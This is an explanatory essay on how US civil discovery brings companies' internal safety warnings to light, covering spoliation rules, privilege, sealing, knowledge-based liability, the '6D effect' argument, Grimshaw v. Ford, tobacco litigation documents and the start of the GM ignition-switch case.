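# Legal discovery and internal communications as a check on risky technology

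## What is discovery, and how do a company's internal messages become public?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, between filing and trial, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. When someone sues a company over a dangerous product, the most important records are often the emails, chat messages, memos, notes and research reports that the company's staff wrote for one another. Outsiders ordinarily never see these.

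Some scholars see discovery as a way to regulate companies as well as to settle private disputes. In *Discovery as Regulation* (2020), the law professor Diego Zambrano argues that Congress leaves the enforcement of many statutes to private plaintiffs, who therefore need investigative powers similar to a government agency's, and that companies change their conduct because of what discovery can expose. Zambrano concedes that the argument is weaker for injury suits under state law, because Congress never chose those plaintiffs as enforcers, but still expects the practical effect on companies to be much the same. Critics reply that discovery is intrusive and far too expensive.

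American discovery is unusually broad. Since 1970, a party to a federal suit has been able to request documents without a judge's permission, and the side that produces them normally bears the cost. In most other countries, a party hands over mainly the documents that support its own case, plus any specific ones a judge orders. In an example Zambrano cites, French plaintiffs who allege hiring discrimination cannot compel the employer to hand over the evidence they need to prove it.

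The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern discovery in federal courts, and most states have modeled their own rules on them. Following one message through discovery shows how the rules work.

### The email and the legal hold

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes home batteries emails her manager that one battery pack in forty overheated in testing, and that she would not ship the product until someone redesigns the vent. If no one has sued the company or is expected to, its mail system may delete the email on the usual schedule, unless some other law requires the company to keep such records.

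A year later a battery catches fire in a family's garage, and the family's lawyer sends the company a letter. A lawsuit is now reasonably foreseeable, so the company has a duty to preserve relevant information. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records, to the engineer, her manager and the technicians who run the mail system. The technicians have to switch off automatic deletion for the accounts concerned.

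The duty to preserve comes from court decisions. The federal rules deal with what happens when a company fails in it, which lawyers call spoliation. For electronic records the governing provision is Rule 37(e), which the rules' drafting committee rewrote in 2015. Under the text in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a judge can impose nothing unless all of the following are true:

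- the company should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or expected;
- it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it;
- the information is lost as a result;
- further discovery cannot restore or replace it.

If the engineer deleted her email but a copy survives in her manager's mailbox, the company faces no penalty under this rule for the deletion. If no copy survives and the loss has harmed the family's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the family's lawyers tell the jury about the deletion.

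An adverse inference is a more serious measure, in which a court permits or requires the assumption that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Before ordering one, the court must find that the company acted with the intent to keep the other side from using the information in the lawsuit. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Some federal appeals courts had previously allowed the inference for negligence, but the committee rejected their approach, reasoning that a careless company may just as easily have lost evidence in its own favor. Once a court finds intent, it need not separately find that the loss did harm. It may order the inference, dismiss the case, enter judgment against the company, or choose a milder measure.

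Allman (2024) describes the standard as one of "specific intent". Direct proof of that is hard to find because few people write down that they are deleting a message to keep it from a court, so judges have to infer intent from circumstances. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in *Judicature*, gives an example: it is suspicious if a company ignored a separate legal duty to keep certain records when it knew of that duty and usually complied.

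Rule 37(e) does not cover records that were lost before the duty to preserve arose. If the battery company's system had deleted all email after ninety days, the engineer's warning would have been gone long before the fire, and the family could not have used the rule to seek a remedy for the loss.

### The request and the search

The family sues. The company may first file a motion to dismiss, and the judge decides whether the claim is plausible enough to go forward. The family can then serve a written request for documents under Rule 34, for example everything concerning overheating in this model of battery. The company normally has 30 days to answer. If its lawyers object, they must give specific reasons and say whether they are withholding anything because of the objection. They might reply that "everything" is too broad and that they will search only the engineering department's email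 from the two years before launch.

Under Rule 26(b)(1), the family can obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant to a party's claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of finding it outweighs the likely benefit. The material need not be admissible at trial.

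Proportionality has been in the discovery rules since 1983. By 2015 it was a separate limit on discovery, and that year's amendment made it part of the definition of what a party may obtain. The amendment ended judges' power to allow discovery, for good cause, of anything relevant to the general "subject matter" of a case. It also removed a phrase about requests "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. Some lawyers had been treating that phrase as the test of what was discoverable, which the committee considered a mistake.

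The committee denied that the 2015 changes were a victory for companies with many documents to hand over. In its notes, included in the Federal Judicial Center text, it warned that a company cannot refuse a request with a boilerplate complaint that it is disproportionate. It also recognized that an injured person may hold almost no documents while the company holds vast numbers, so the burden of discovery falls more heavily on the company, "and properly so". Reports of other incidents involving the same product remain discoverable. Zambrano found it unclear whether the 2015 changes had substantially narrowed discovery in practice.

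Which documents a company must hand over depends largely on the individual judge. Endo's 2023 article *Discovery Dark Matter* shows that in many districts, magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, rule first on discovery disputes. The losing party can ask the district judge to review the ruling, but appeals to a higher court are rare. When Endo wrote, the Supreme Court had decided only six cases squarely about discovery since John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Two families with the same complaint against the same company could therefore get rather different documents.

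Searching a company's messages is difficult mostly because there are so many. The company's lawyers choose which employees' accounts to include and search them for keywords such as "overheat" and "vent." They may also use predictive coding, in which lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not and software ranks the rest by their similarity to the relevant ones. Endo (2019), in *Discovery Hydraulics*, argues that the chief difficulty is now that electronic records have multiplied faster than traditional ways of reading them can handle, rather than deliberate abuse of discovery. On this view, sampling and predictive coding are attractive because they can cut costs without losing information.

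Documents lead to depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. Under Rule 30 the family's lawyers can question the engineer for one day of up to seven hours, unless the parties agree or the judge orders otherwise. They will show her the email and ask what the test results were, who read her warning, and what her manager said about it in the corridor. Discovery can therefore reach conversations that nobody wrote down, if someone remembers them and answers truthfully.

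### What the company may withhold

Before the company hands anything over, its lawyers remove what the law lets them withhold. Attorney-client privilege is the right to withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The leading case on this privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981).

Upjohn, a drug maker, learned in 1976 that a foreign subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win government business. Its general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad and, with outside lawyers, interviewed dozens of employees. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court held that privilege covered only the "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. It feared that a wider privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts and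 would create a "zone of silence" in the company. The Supreme Court rejected this limit, reasoning that middle- and lower-level employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need.

Privilege protects what an employee told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. If the battery company's lawyer had asked the engineer about the overheating in order to advise on the company's legal position, the company could withhold her reply, but it could not stop the family's lawyers from questioning her under oath about what happened in the heat test. Privilege does not cover her actual email, because she sent it to a manager and it concerned a vent.

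People still get this distinction wrong. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the Court's statement about facts to seek the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. That statement lets a party question witnesses about what they know, but it does not give the party access to the lawyer's notes.

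Work-product protection covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, usually by or for lawyers. If the battery company's lawyers commission a laboratory to repeat the heat test after the fire, the laboratory's report is probably protected. The family can still obtain such material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship, though a lawyer's own thoughts and theories have much stronger protection. In an earlier case that it quoted in *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that if opponents could read lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". An engineer could make the same argument for her own candor, but the general rules give her no comparable protection.

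A computer program does not take the place of a lawyer either. In *United States v. Heppner*, a case discussed on EDRM's *Privilege* page, Judge Jed Rakoff held that certain AI-generated documents were neither privileged nor work product, partly because no attorney had directed their creation. This is one trial judge's ruling, but an employee who discusses a safety concern with a chatbot on her own initiative would be unwise to count on the conversation staying secret.

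Under the crime-fraud exception, a company also loses privilege if it uses the legal advice to further a crime or fraud. For example, managers lose the privilege if they ask a lawyer to help draft a false safety certificate, but not if they ask whether they must report the overheating. The judge may read the disputed documents in private to decide whether the exception applies.

The company's lawyers must describe whatever they withhold on these grounds in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. They usually do this in a privilege log, which lists the items with their dates, authors and the reasons for withholding them. The rules do not strictly require a log, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025). Amendments in force since December 1, 2025 require the parties to discuss at the start of discovery how and when they will describe what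 they withhold. According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note*, the amendments were meant to address the "serious problems" that arise when a log arrives just before the deadline, too late for anyone to contest it.

### Protective orders and unsealing

The company now gives the engineer's email to the family's lawyers, very likely marked "Confidential," but the public still can't see it. Under Rule 26(c), a judge may, for good cause, issue a protective order that limits who may see or use records handed over in discovery. Both sides often ask for one. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide for judges, explains that they do so because companies hand over documents more readily when they know the documents won't necessarily become public.

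The U.S. Supreme Court approved the use of protective orders, which limit what a party can do with material it obtains in discovery, in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). A religious group and its leader had sued the newspaper, which sought the names of the group's donors and members in discovery. The trial court ordered the group to hand over the names and forbade the newspaper to publish them. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the newspaper's right to free speech. The newspaper had the information only because a court had compelled its disclosure, and discovery exists to help people prepare, try or settle a case. The Court added that depositions and written questions have never been public parts of a trial.

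Even without a protective order, most produced documents would stay in lawyers' files. Federal Rule 5(d) bars parties from filing discovery material with the court until they use it in the case. Some courts are stricter. *Filing of Discovery Documents*, a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, allows only excerpts that bear directly on the matter before the court. The other side may quote only a few dozen of the thousands of pages a company produces. Most suits settle or otherwise end before trial.

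The engineer's email can become public when the company asks for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. The family's lawyers respond with a brief that quotes her warning. Because of the protective order, they file the brief under seal, and the public version has a black bar in place of the quotation. But the email is now part of what the judge will consider in deciding the case. Judges generally start from a presumption that the public may read papers filed to influence a court's decision, although the public has no right of access to documents that stay in a lawyer's file.

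Unsealing is a court's decision to open such a filing to the public. The family can ask for it, and so can a newspaper that is not otherwise involved in the case. The company must then justify keeping each document sealed. Federal courts in California, where many technology companies are sued, require "compelling reasons" to seal papers closely related to the merits of a case. Protecting a trade secret or a customer's medical details may qualify, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits will not. Papers attached to a side dispute about discovery can usually stay sealed on the same showing of good cause that supported the protective order.

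Courts can also delay public access to evidence until after judgment. In the D.C. Circuit's *In Re the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1985), journalists sought documents and depositions from the oil company Mobil that the parties had used at summary judgment and at trial. The trial judge had kept them closed until after judgment, and the appeals court let the delay stand. Lower courts have nonetheless extended the presumption of access to various pretrial hearings, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' guide *B. Pre-trial proceedings*.

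If the case does reach a jury, the family's lawyers will want to read the email aloud. The rules of evidence exclude many statements made outside court, but they let a party use an employee's statement about her own work against her employer. Once the judge admits the email, a lawyer puts it on a screen, and anyone in the courtroom can copy it down.

### Subpoenas, leaks and legislatures

Internal messages also come out without a private lawsuit. A government office can issue an investigative subpoena, which is an order to hand over records, before anyone has sued. A 2002 Justice Department report counted about 335 separate powers to issue such subpoenas in the federal executive branch. Zambrano finds these powers broader than discovery in most respects. Judges tolerate "fishing expeditions" by agencies that they would refuse to a private plaintiff, and companies almost never succeed in challenging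 a subpoena for its scope or burden. In one case, a court enforced labor-board subpoenas in an investigation of McDonald's franchises over objections that compliance would cost more than $1 million, when the most the company stood to lose was $50,000. Privilege still applies, and *Upjohn* itself arose from a tax summons. Agencies also tend to keep what they collect confidential until they bring a case or publish a report, so the public may not learn what the records contain for years.

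An employee can leak documents without any legal power, by copying them and giving them to a reporter or a regulator. She alone decides what to take. Nobody tests the documents for relevance, and no opposing party can demand the rest, so the selection can be one-sided and incomplete. She may lose her job or be sued for breach of confidence, although whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, mainly those to government.

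A legislative committee may subpoena a company's internal documents, or an employee may give them to the committee voluntarily. Committee members can publish what they receive without waiting for a trial, and committees of the US Congress have long maintained that attorney-client privilege does not bind them.

A protective order covers only what a party learned through discovery, as the U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *Seattle Times*, so it does not restrict documents that come out by these other routes. If the engineer gives her own copy of the email to a reporter, the order in the family's lawsuit does not stop the newspaper from printing it.

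## Why does it matter in court what a company knew?

The engineer's warning about overheating batteries would help the family much more with some legal claims than with others. People injured by a product usually sue on several grounds at once, and the grounds differ in what the company must have known to be liable.

### What the plaintiff must prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. To show that a fire was foreseeable, the family would have to prove only that a reasonably careful battery maker would have foreseen it, whether or not anyone at the battery company did. The email makes this much easier to prove, since the company can hardly call a danger unforeseeable after its own engineer described it.

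Claims for failure to warn work similarly. In most states, a manufacturer must warn buyers of serious risks that it knew about or could have discovered from the science of the time.

What a company knew matters less in a claim that the design was defective, at least in states that apply strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, the California Court of Appeal set out two tests that the state's highest court had adopted in 1978. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the manufacturer cannot show that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. For the second test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible,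 and what it would have cost. Both tests judge the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. The engineer's email would still be useful evidence about the danger and the alternative vent, but the family could win without it.

A fraud claim depends on what the company knew. The family would have to prove that the company lied about the battery or hid something it had a duty to disclose, that it did so knowingly or without caring about the truth, and that they relied on what it told them. In one case that reached the California Supreme Court, buyers of a used car accused Ford of concealing the car's transmission repairs when reselling it. The jury gave them $17,811.60 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, though judges later cut the punitive award sharply. Many consumer protection statutes require less proof than fraud does, so a misleading advertisement can violate them even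 if the company believed it.

Internal messages are often most valuable to a plaintiff who wants punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for the harm. In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that consciously disregarding a probable danger can count as the "malice" that such damages require, even if the defendant didn't want to hurt anyone. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant knew of the danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. Few companies admit to that, so plaintiffs look for evidence of it in company email.

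California has since made punitive damages harder to win. Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains that plaintiffs now need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Under a 1980 amendment, they must also show that an officer, director or managing agent of the company committed or approved the wrongdoing. The battery engineer's email to her manager might not be enough if nobody more senior read it.

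### What a company gains by not knowing

A company cannot escape a negligence claim just by staying ignorant, because the law treats it as knowing what a careful company would have found out. This is called constructive knowledge. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a suit by an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products and keep up with research. If a competent battery maker would have run a heat test, a company that skipped it is not much better off on a negligence claim than one that ran it and ignored the result.

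Willful blindness is the deliberate avoidance of a fact that one already suspects. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated the company as though it had known of the rival's patent.

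These doctrines reduce the advantage of not knowing but do not eliminate it. A plaintiff who can prove only that the company should have run a test may win compensation, but will generally not get punitive damages and cannot show fraud. Willful blindness is also hard to prove, because a manager who suspects a problem and never orders a test may leave no record of the suspicion.

### The 6D effect

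In November 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The 6D effect*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that written warnings can make companies more careful. The name comes from the phrase "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Casper reasons that it is relatively hard to hold a company liable for a risk when nobody can prove the company knew about it. A written warning that the other side can obtain in discovery provides that proof. Managers who understand this have a reason to deal with the danger, so a single email can be very influential, especially if it comes from an employee.

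Casper acknowledges that the same fear leads companies to avoid discussing risks in writing. He still advises people at companies doing risky work to insist on discussing risks in writing, and he wants AI developers to adopt explicit policies of documenting every discussion of risk.

The starting point is too strong as a description of the law. A plaintiff can win on negligence without proving actual knowledge, and on strict liability without proving any fault. The starting point fits punitive damages and fraud much better. Two of the post's three examples also give it little support.

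The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. Casper writes that ignored fire-safety warnings, found in discovery, were a big factor in a large settlement in 2023. But much of the evidence came out through a public inquiry set up by the British government, with its own power to compel witnesses and documents. Residents had also published warnings on a blog before the fire. Because the civil claims settled, no court decided how much the warnings counted.

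Another is *Hardwick v. 3M*, a suit about PFAS, the "forever chemicals" found in many consumer products. Casper describes it as having ended in 2022 with a ruling against a company that had known of the risks since the 1970s, but there was no such ruling. According to a timeline from ACOEL, the American College of Environmental Lawyers, the trial court in March 2022 allowed Kevin Hardwick, a firefighter, to sue on behalf of about 11.8 million Ohio residents, but it did not decide whether anyone was liable. Later in the same month as Casper's post, the Sixth Circuit told the trial court to dismiss the case (*Hardwick v. 3M Co*, 2023). Hardwick had sued ten companies without tracing the chemicals in his blood to any one of them, so the appeals court never considered what 3M knew.

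The remaining example is *Grimshaw*, which supports Casper better.

### Grimshaw v. Ford

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a California freeway with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw as her passenger. The car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with disfiguring burns and needed many operations.

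Ford developed the Pinto in a rush, aiming for a price of no more than $2,000, and placed the fuel tank to suit the styling. The tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision. In Ford's own crash tests at 21 miles per hour, the tank punctured and leaked. The federal government was then proposing that cars survive a 20-mile-per-hour impact without significant leakage. Prototypes passed the tests when they had a rubber bladder inside the tank or a stronger rear structure. The California Court of Appeal, which had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, found that $15.30 worth of changes per car would have made the tank safe in a collision with a Ford Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

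The plaintiffs used testimony and documents to prove what Ford's managers knew. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash-testing program, told the jury that top management went ahead knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed and that cheap fixes existed. Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command. The jury also had Exhibit 125, a report engineers presented in April 1971 at a meeting chaired by a vice president. The engineers recommended putting off protective "flak suits" or bladders, which would cost $4 to $8 per car, from 1974 until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

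After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. Gray's family received about $560,000 but no punitive damages, which California did not allow in their kind of claim. The trial judge calculated that Grimshaw's punitive award was 44 times his compensation and found it excessive. He said he would order a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages instead. Grimshaw accepted, and both sides appealed.

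The appeals court upheld the reduced punitive award of $3.5 million. It found substantial evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injuring people. It also reasoned that without punitive damages, a manufacturer may find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix a defect. Yet the award was less than 0.05 percent of Ford's net worth of $7.7 billion.

### The "Pinto memo"

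Most people associate the case with a different document, the Grush-Saunby report, named for the two Ford employees who wrote it. In the popular account, Ford calculated that compensating burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than fixing the car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz challenged this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which was considering a new rule. The memo dealt with fires after rollovers, not after rear-end collisions. It covered American cars in general and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, according to a summary of Schwartz's findings in WardsAuto.

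The memo's arithmetic fits that reading. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that the memo compared a cost of $137.5 million, at $11 per vehicle, with benefits of $49.6 million. That cost implies 12.5 million vehicles, while the 1978 recall of the Pinto and its sister model, the Mercury Bobcat, covered about 1.4 million.

The memo valued each life at $200,000. Schwartz traced this figure to the regulators, while Viscusi attributes it to typical court awards for a death. He objects that these awards mainly replace lost income, so they greatly understate what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

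The trial judge excluded the memo, according to the appeals court's opinion. Viscusi also writes that the plaintiffs used it in court, but the opinion is better evidence on that point. Copp could still testify that Ford weighed "life and limb" against savings and profits, and Grimshaw's lawyer told the jury that there was "plenty of documentation" for this. Ford complained on appeal that the lawyer was relying on an excluded document. The court answered that other documents also showed Ford delaying safety features because of their cost. The jury therefore heard about Ford's cost-benefit analyses without seeing the famous memo.

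The jury also never saw Ford's statistics comparing the Pinto with other cars. The judge excluded Ford's Washington State data, and the appeals court agreed that they covered too few Pinto fires and came from unreliable reports. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005) cites figures that Schwartz gathered, which show 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year per million Pintos on the road, against 7.3 for small cars in general. In rear-end fires, the kind of accident that burned Grimshaw, the Pinto's fatality rate was higher, at 2.74 against 2.24 for comparable cars, though Schwartz warned against drawing firm conclusions from those numbers. The crash tests and Exhibit 125 were good evidence that Ford knew of a defect, but the jury could not learn from them how much more dangerous the Pinto was than its rivals.

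Schwartz saw a conflict in the law. A manufacturer can defend a design in court by weighing its benefits against its dangers, and this test encourages companies to do that weighing in advance. But he thought many hesitate to do it because jurors find it unconscionable. Researchers have since studied this reaction in experiments.

### Does the warning need to be in writing?

Several commenters on Casper's post doubted that putting a warning in writing adds much. An engineer willing to point to her email in court could instead testify that she warned her boss. The company probably wouldn't deny the conversation, because the other side could then show the jury any policy that discouraged written records. It would more likely reply that other engineers had disagreed with her.

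Copp's role in *Grimshaw* partly supports this objection. He was the plaintiffs' main witness on what management knew, and he described conversations as well as documents. But the plaintiffs' lawyers first met him in January 1977, more than four years after the accident, and one of them told the judge he feared losing the witness if Ford learned his name. Ford attacked Copp's credibility, saying it had dismissed him for absences and poor work, while Copp said Ford had forced him out for speaking up about safety. Exhibit 125 and the crash-test reports supported his testimony about what management knew. Lawyers can find a written warning even if they have never heard of its author, and it does not depend on anyone's memory.

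The commenters also worried about harmless messages. Engineers often speculate about remote dangers, and a skilled lawyer can make a passing worry look like a confession. The company may then settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more, or make a change that does no good. One commenter, a railway engineer, said someone had once noted in an email that train drivers could sound their horns more quietly than regulations required. New trains have louder horns as a result, which in the engineer's view annoy the neighbors without saving anyone. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how an email can lead a company to reduce its legal risk without making anyone safer.

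### What one email could be worth

An invented example shows when a written warning changes a company's decision. Suppose a company can remove a danger from its product for $20 million. If it does nothing, there is a 2% chance of an accident that causes $1.5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $30 million, which is more than the fix costs, so society is better off with the fix.

A company that cares only about money will instead compare the $20 million with what it expects to pay in court. The expected payment is the chance of an accident, times the chance that a court then holds the company liable, times the damages.

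| Situation | Chance of liability after an accident | Damages | Expected payment | Does the company fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written warning | 30% | $1.5 billion | $9 million | No |
| Written warning | 80% | $1.5 billion | $24 million | Yes |
| Written warning, plus punitive damages equal to the harm | 80% | $3 billion | $48 million | Yes |
| The same, but the company is worth only $600 million | 80% | $600 million at most | $9.6 million | No |

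Without punitive damages, the company fixes the danger only if its chance of being held liable is above two-thirds, because two-thirds of $30 million is $20 million. The email changes the company's decision because it raises that chance from 30% to 80%. If the email had raised the chance only to 60%, the company would still have done nothing.

The email also gives the company a reason to wish nobody had written it. The company spends $20 million on the fix because of the warning, when it would otherwise expect to pay $9 million. The $11 million it would save if the engineer kept quiet is one motive for rules about what employees may put in writing.

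Punitive damages can also make the company spend too much on prevention. With an expected payment of $48 million, it would spend up to that amount to prevent $30 million of expected harm. If the chance of an accident were only 1%, the expected harm would be $15 million, so the $20 million fix would not be worth making. The company would make it anyway, because it would otherwise expect to pay $24 million in court. Some punitive damages are still justified when a company has a chance of escaping liability. In the original example, with an 80% chance of liability, an award of $375 million on top of compensation would bring the expected payment to $30 million, equal to the expected harm.

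None of this works on a company that cannot pay the damages. The company worth $600 million can lose no more than that, however large the verdict. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable, its expected loss would be only $12 million, less than the cost of the fix.

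## What did discovery show about tobacco, cars and aircraft?

*Grimshaw* depended on a few test reports and one former executive. In three later cases, involving cigarettes, a car's ignition switch and an airliner, many more internal records became public. The records came out by different routes and after very different delays.

### Tobacco

American smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) write in *Decades of Deceit* that the companies paid nothing in settlements or awards for four decades. The three, who represented Minnesota in its suit against the industry, attribute this largely to the companies hiding documents and exhausting their opponents. They quote a 1988 memo in which a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds explained that the company won by making the other side spend all of its money.

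The first big disclosure was a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of company papers. In May 1994 a set reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Glantz (2025), in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here*, counts 1,381 documents and about 9,000 pages. In one of them, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A month before Glantz received the papers, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson sued to stop the university from sharing the documents, and lost.

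Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross sued the industry that August to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. Many lawyers thought the leaked papers made further discovery unnecessary, but Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, recalls that her team suspected the best documents were still in the companies' files. The companies objected to almost every request, and their lawyers claimed not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The team also wanted the indexes that these lawyers had made of the companies' documents, and getting them took sixteen months and eight orders from the trial court. The companies eventually produced about 35 million pages, compared with 1.7 million in all the smokers' cases of the 1980s combined.

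The hardest fight was over privilege. The companies had passed much of their research through lawyers, and notes from a 1978 industry meeting record a complaint that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its science to the lawyers. The Minnesota courts held that many of the papers contained science, not legal advice, and that the crime-fraud exception applied to others. About 40,000 documents the companies had claimed as privileged became public near the end of the trial, after the U.S. Supreme Court refused to intervene.

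The papers showed what the companies' scientists had believed, and when:

- In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.
- In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, visited American companies and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.
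- In 1969 William Dunn of Philip Morris wrote that cigarette smoke was of course a drug, but that letting this idea leave the building had "dangerous FDA implications".

Teague drew on published studies, so anyone with access to a medical library could have read much of the same evidence. Discovery added proof that people inside the industry accepted that evidence while the companies publicly denied it. In a 1970 letter that Ciresi and colleagues quote, the industry lawyer David Hardy warned Brown & Williamson that evidence of "actual knowledge" would greatly help to prove a smoker's case and could support punitive damages.

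The Minnesota settlement came 45 years after Teague's survey. In 1960 a jury rejected a smoker's claim against R.J. Reynolds, and the trial judge concluded that the jurors had never got past the question of whether smoking had caused the cancer. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that the hidden papers would have changed the verdict. They are advocates, but Teague's survey was in R.J. Reynolds's files and dealt with the question on which the smoker lost.

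The case settled in May 1998, just before it went to the jury. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. According to MPR News's *10 years ago today* (2008), they also had to give up cigarette billboards and set up a depository for their documents. There were actually two depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, and the settlement kept them open to the public for ten years. Later in 1998 the companies settled with 46 more states and agreed to post the documents from those cases on their websites. The UCSF Industry Documents Library opened a permanent online archive in 2002, starting with 40 million pages.

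The U.S. Justice Department brought its own suit under a racketeering law. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had falsely denied the harms of smoking for decades. She found that scientists had not reached a consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, but that the companies had already recognized the growing evidence internally. The Los Angeles Times, in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, contrasted these findings with the minor sanctions she imposed, which she blamed on an appeals court ruling that limited the remedies she could order. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, these ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Her ruling also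 required the companies to keep publishing their litigation documents until 2021.

The UCSF archive now covers several industries, including opioids and chemicals. It held 24,182,266 documents in May 2025, and Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* puts the total at over 26 million. About 20 million concern tobacco, according to Glantz's *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. By the end of 2024, the library's bibliography listed 1,209 publications that cite its documents, according to its *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025). One of these, *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, traces how industry scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated what they told an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products.

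### General Motors' ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and skidded into another car. The ignition switch had slipped out of the "run" position. When that happens, the engine stops, steering and braking become harder, and the airbags may not inflate in a crash.

Her parents sued General Motors (GM). Their expert X-rayed switches from early and late model years and found that they differed, as Electronic Design recounts in *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The newer switch had a stronger spring and plunger, which made the key harder to turn by accident, but it carried the old part number. When the family's lawyer asked about the difference in an April 2013 deposition, Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, denied ordering any change. The family settled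 later that year. Records that emerged afterwards showed that DeGiorgio had approved the new design in April 2006. The ABA Journal reported that the case was revived because the records contradicted his deposition.

GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. Valukas described a company where different people each knew part of the explanation. An employee studying airbag failures noticed that they stopped after model year 2007 and wondered whether someone had changed the switch, but DeGiorgio told him no. Because the part number was the same, GM's investigators could not easily tell that the switch had changed, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A Wisconsin state trooper had connected the switch to an airbag failure in 2007, but his report sat unread in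 GM's files. By 2011 GM's outside lawyers were also sending warnings.

The internal investigator who took over in 2011 did not finish until late 2013. Thompson (2014) reported for Reuters that he missed reports of deaths in another GM model, the Saturn Ion. Emails from Delphi, the switch's supplier, finally showed him when the part had changed. Valukas also described the "GM salute", in which employees at a meeting crossed their arms and pointed at one another to show that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

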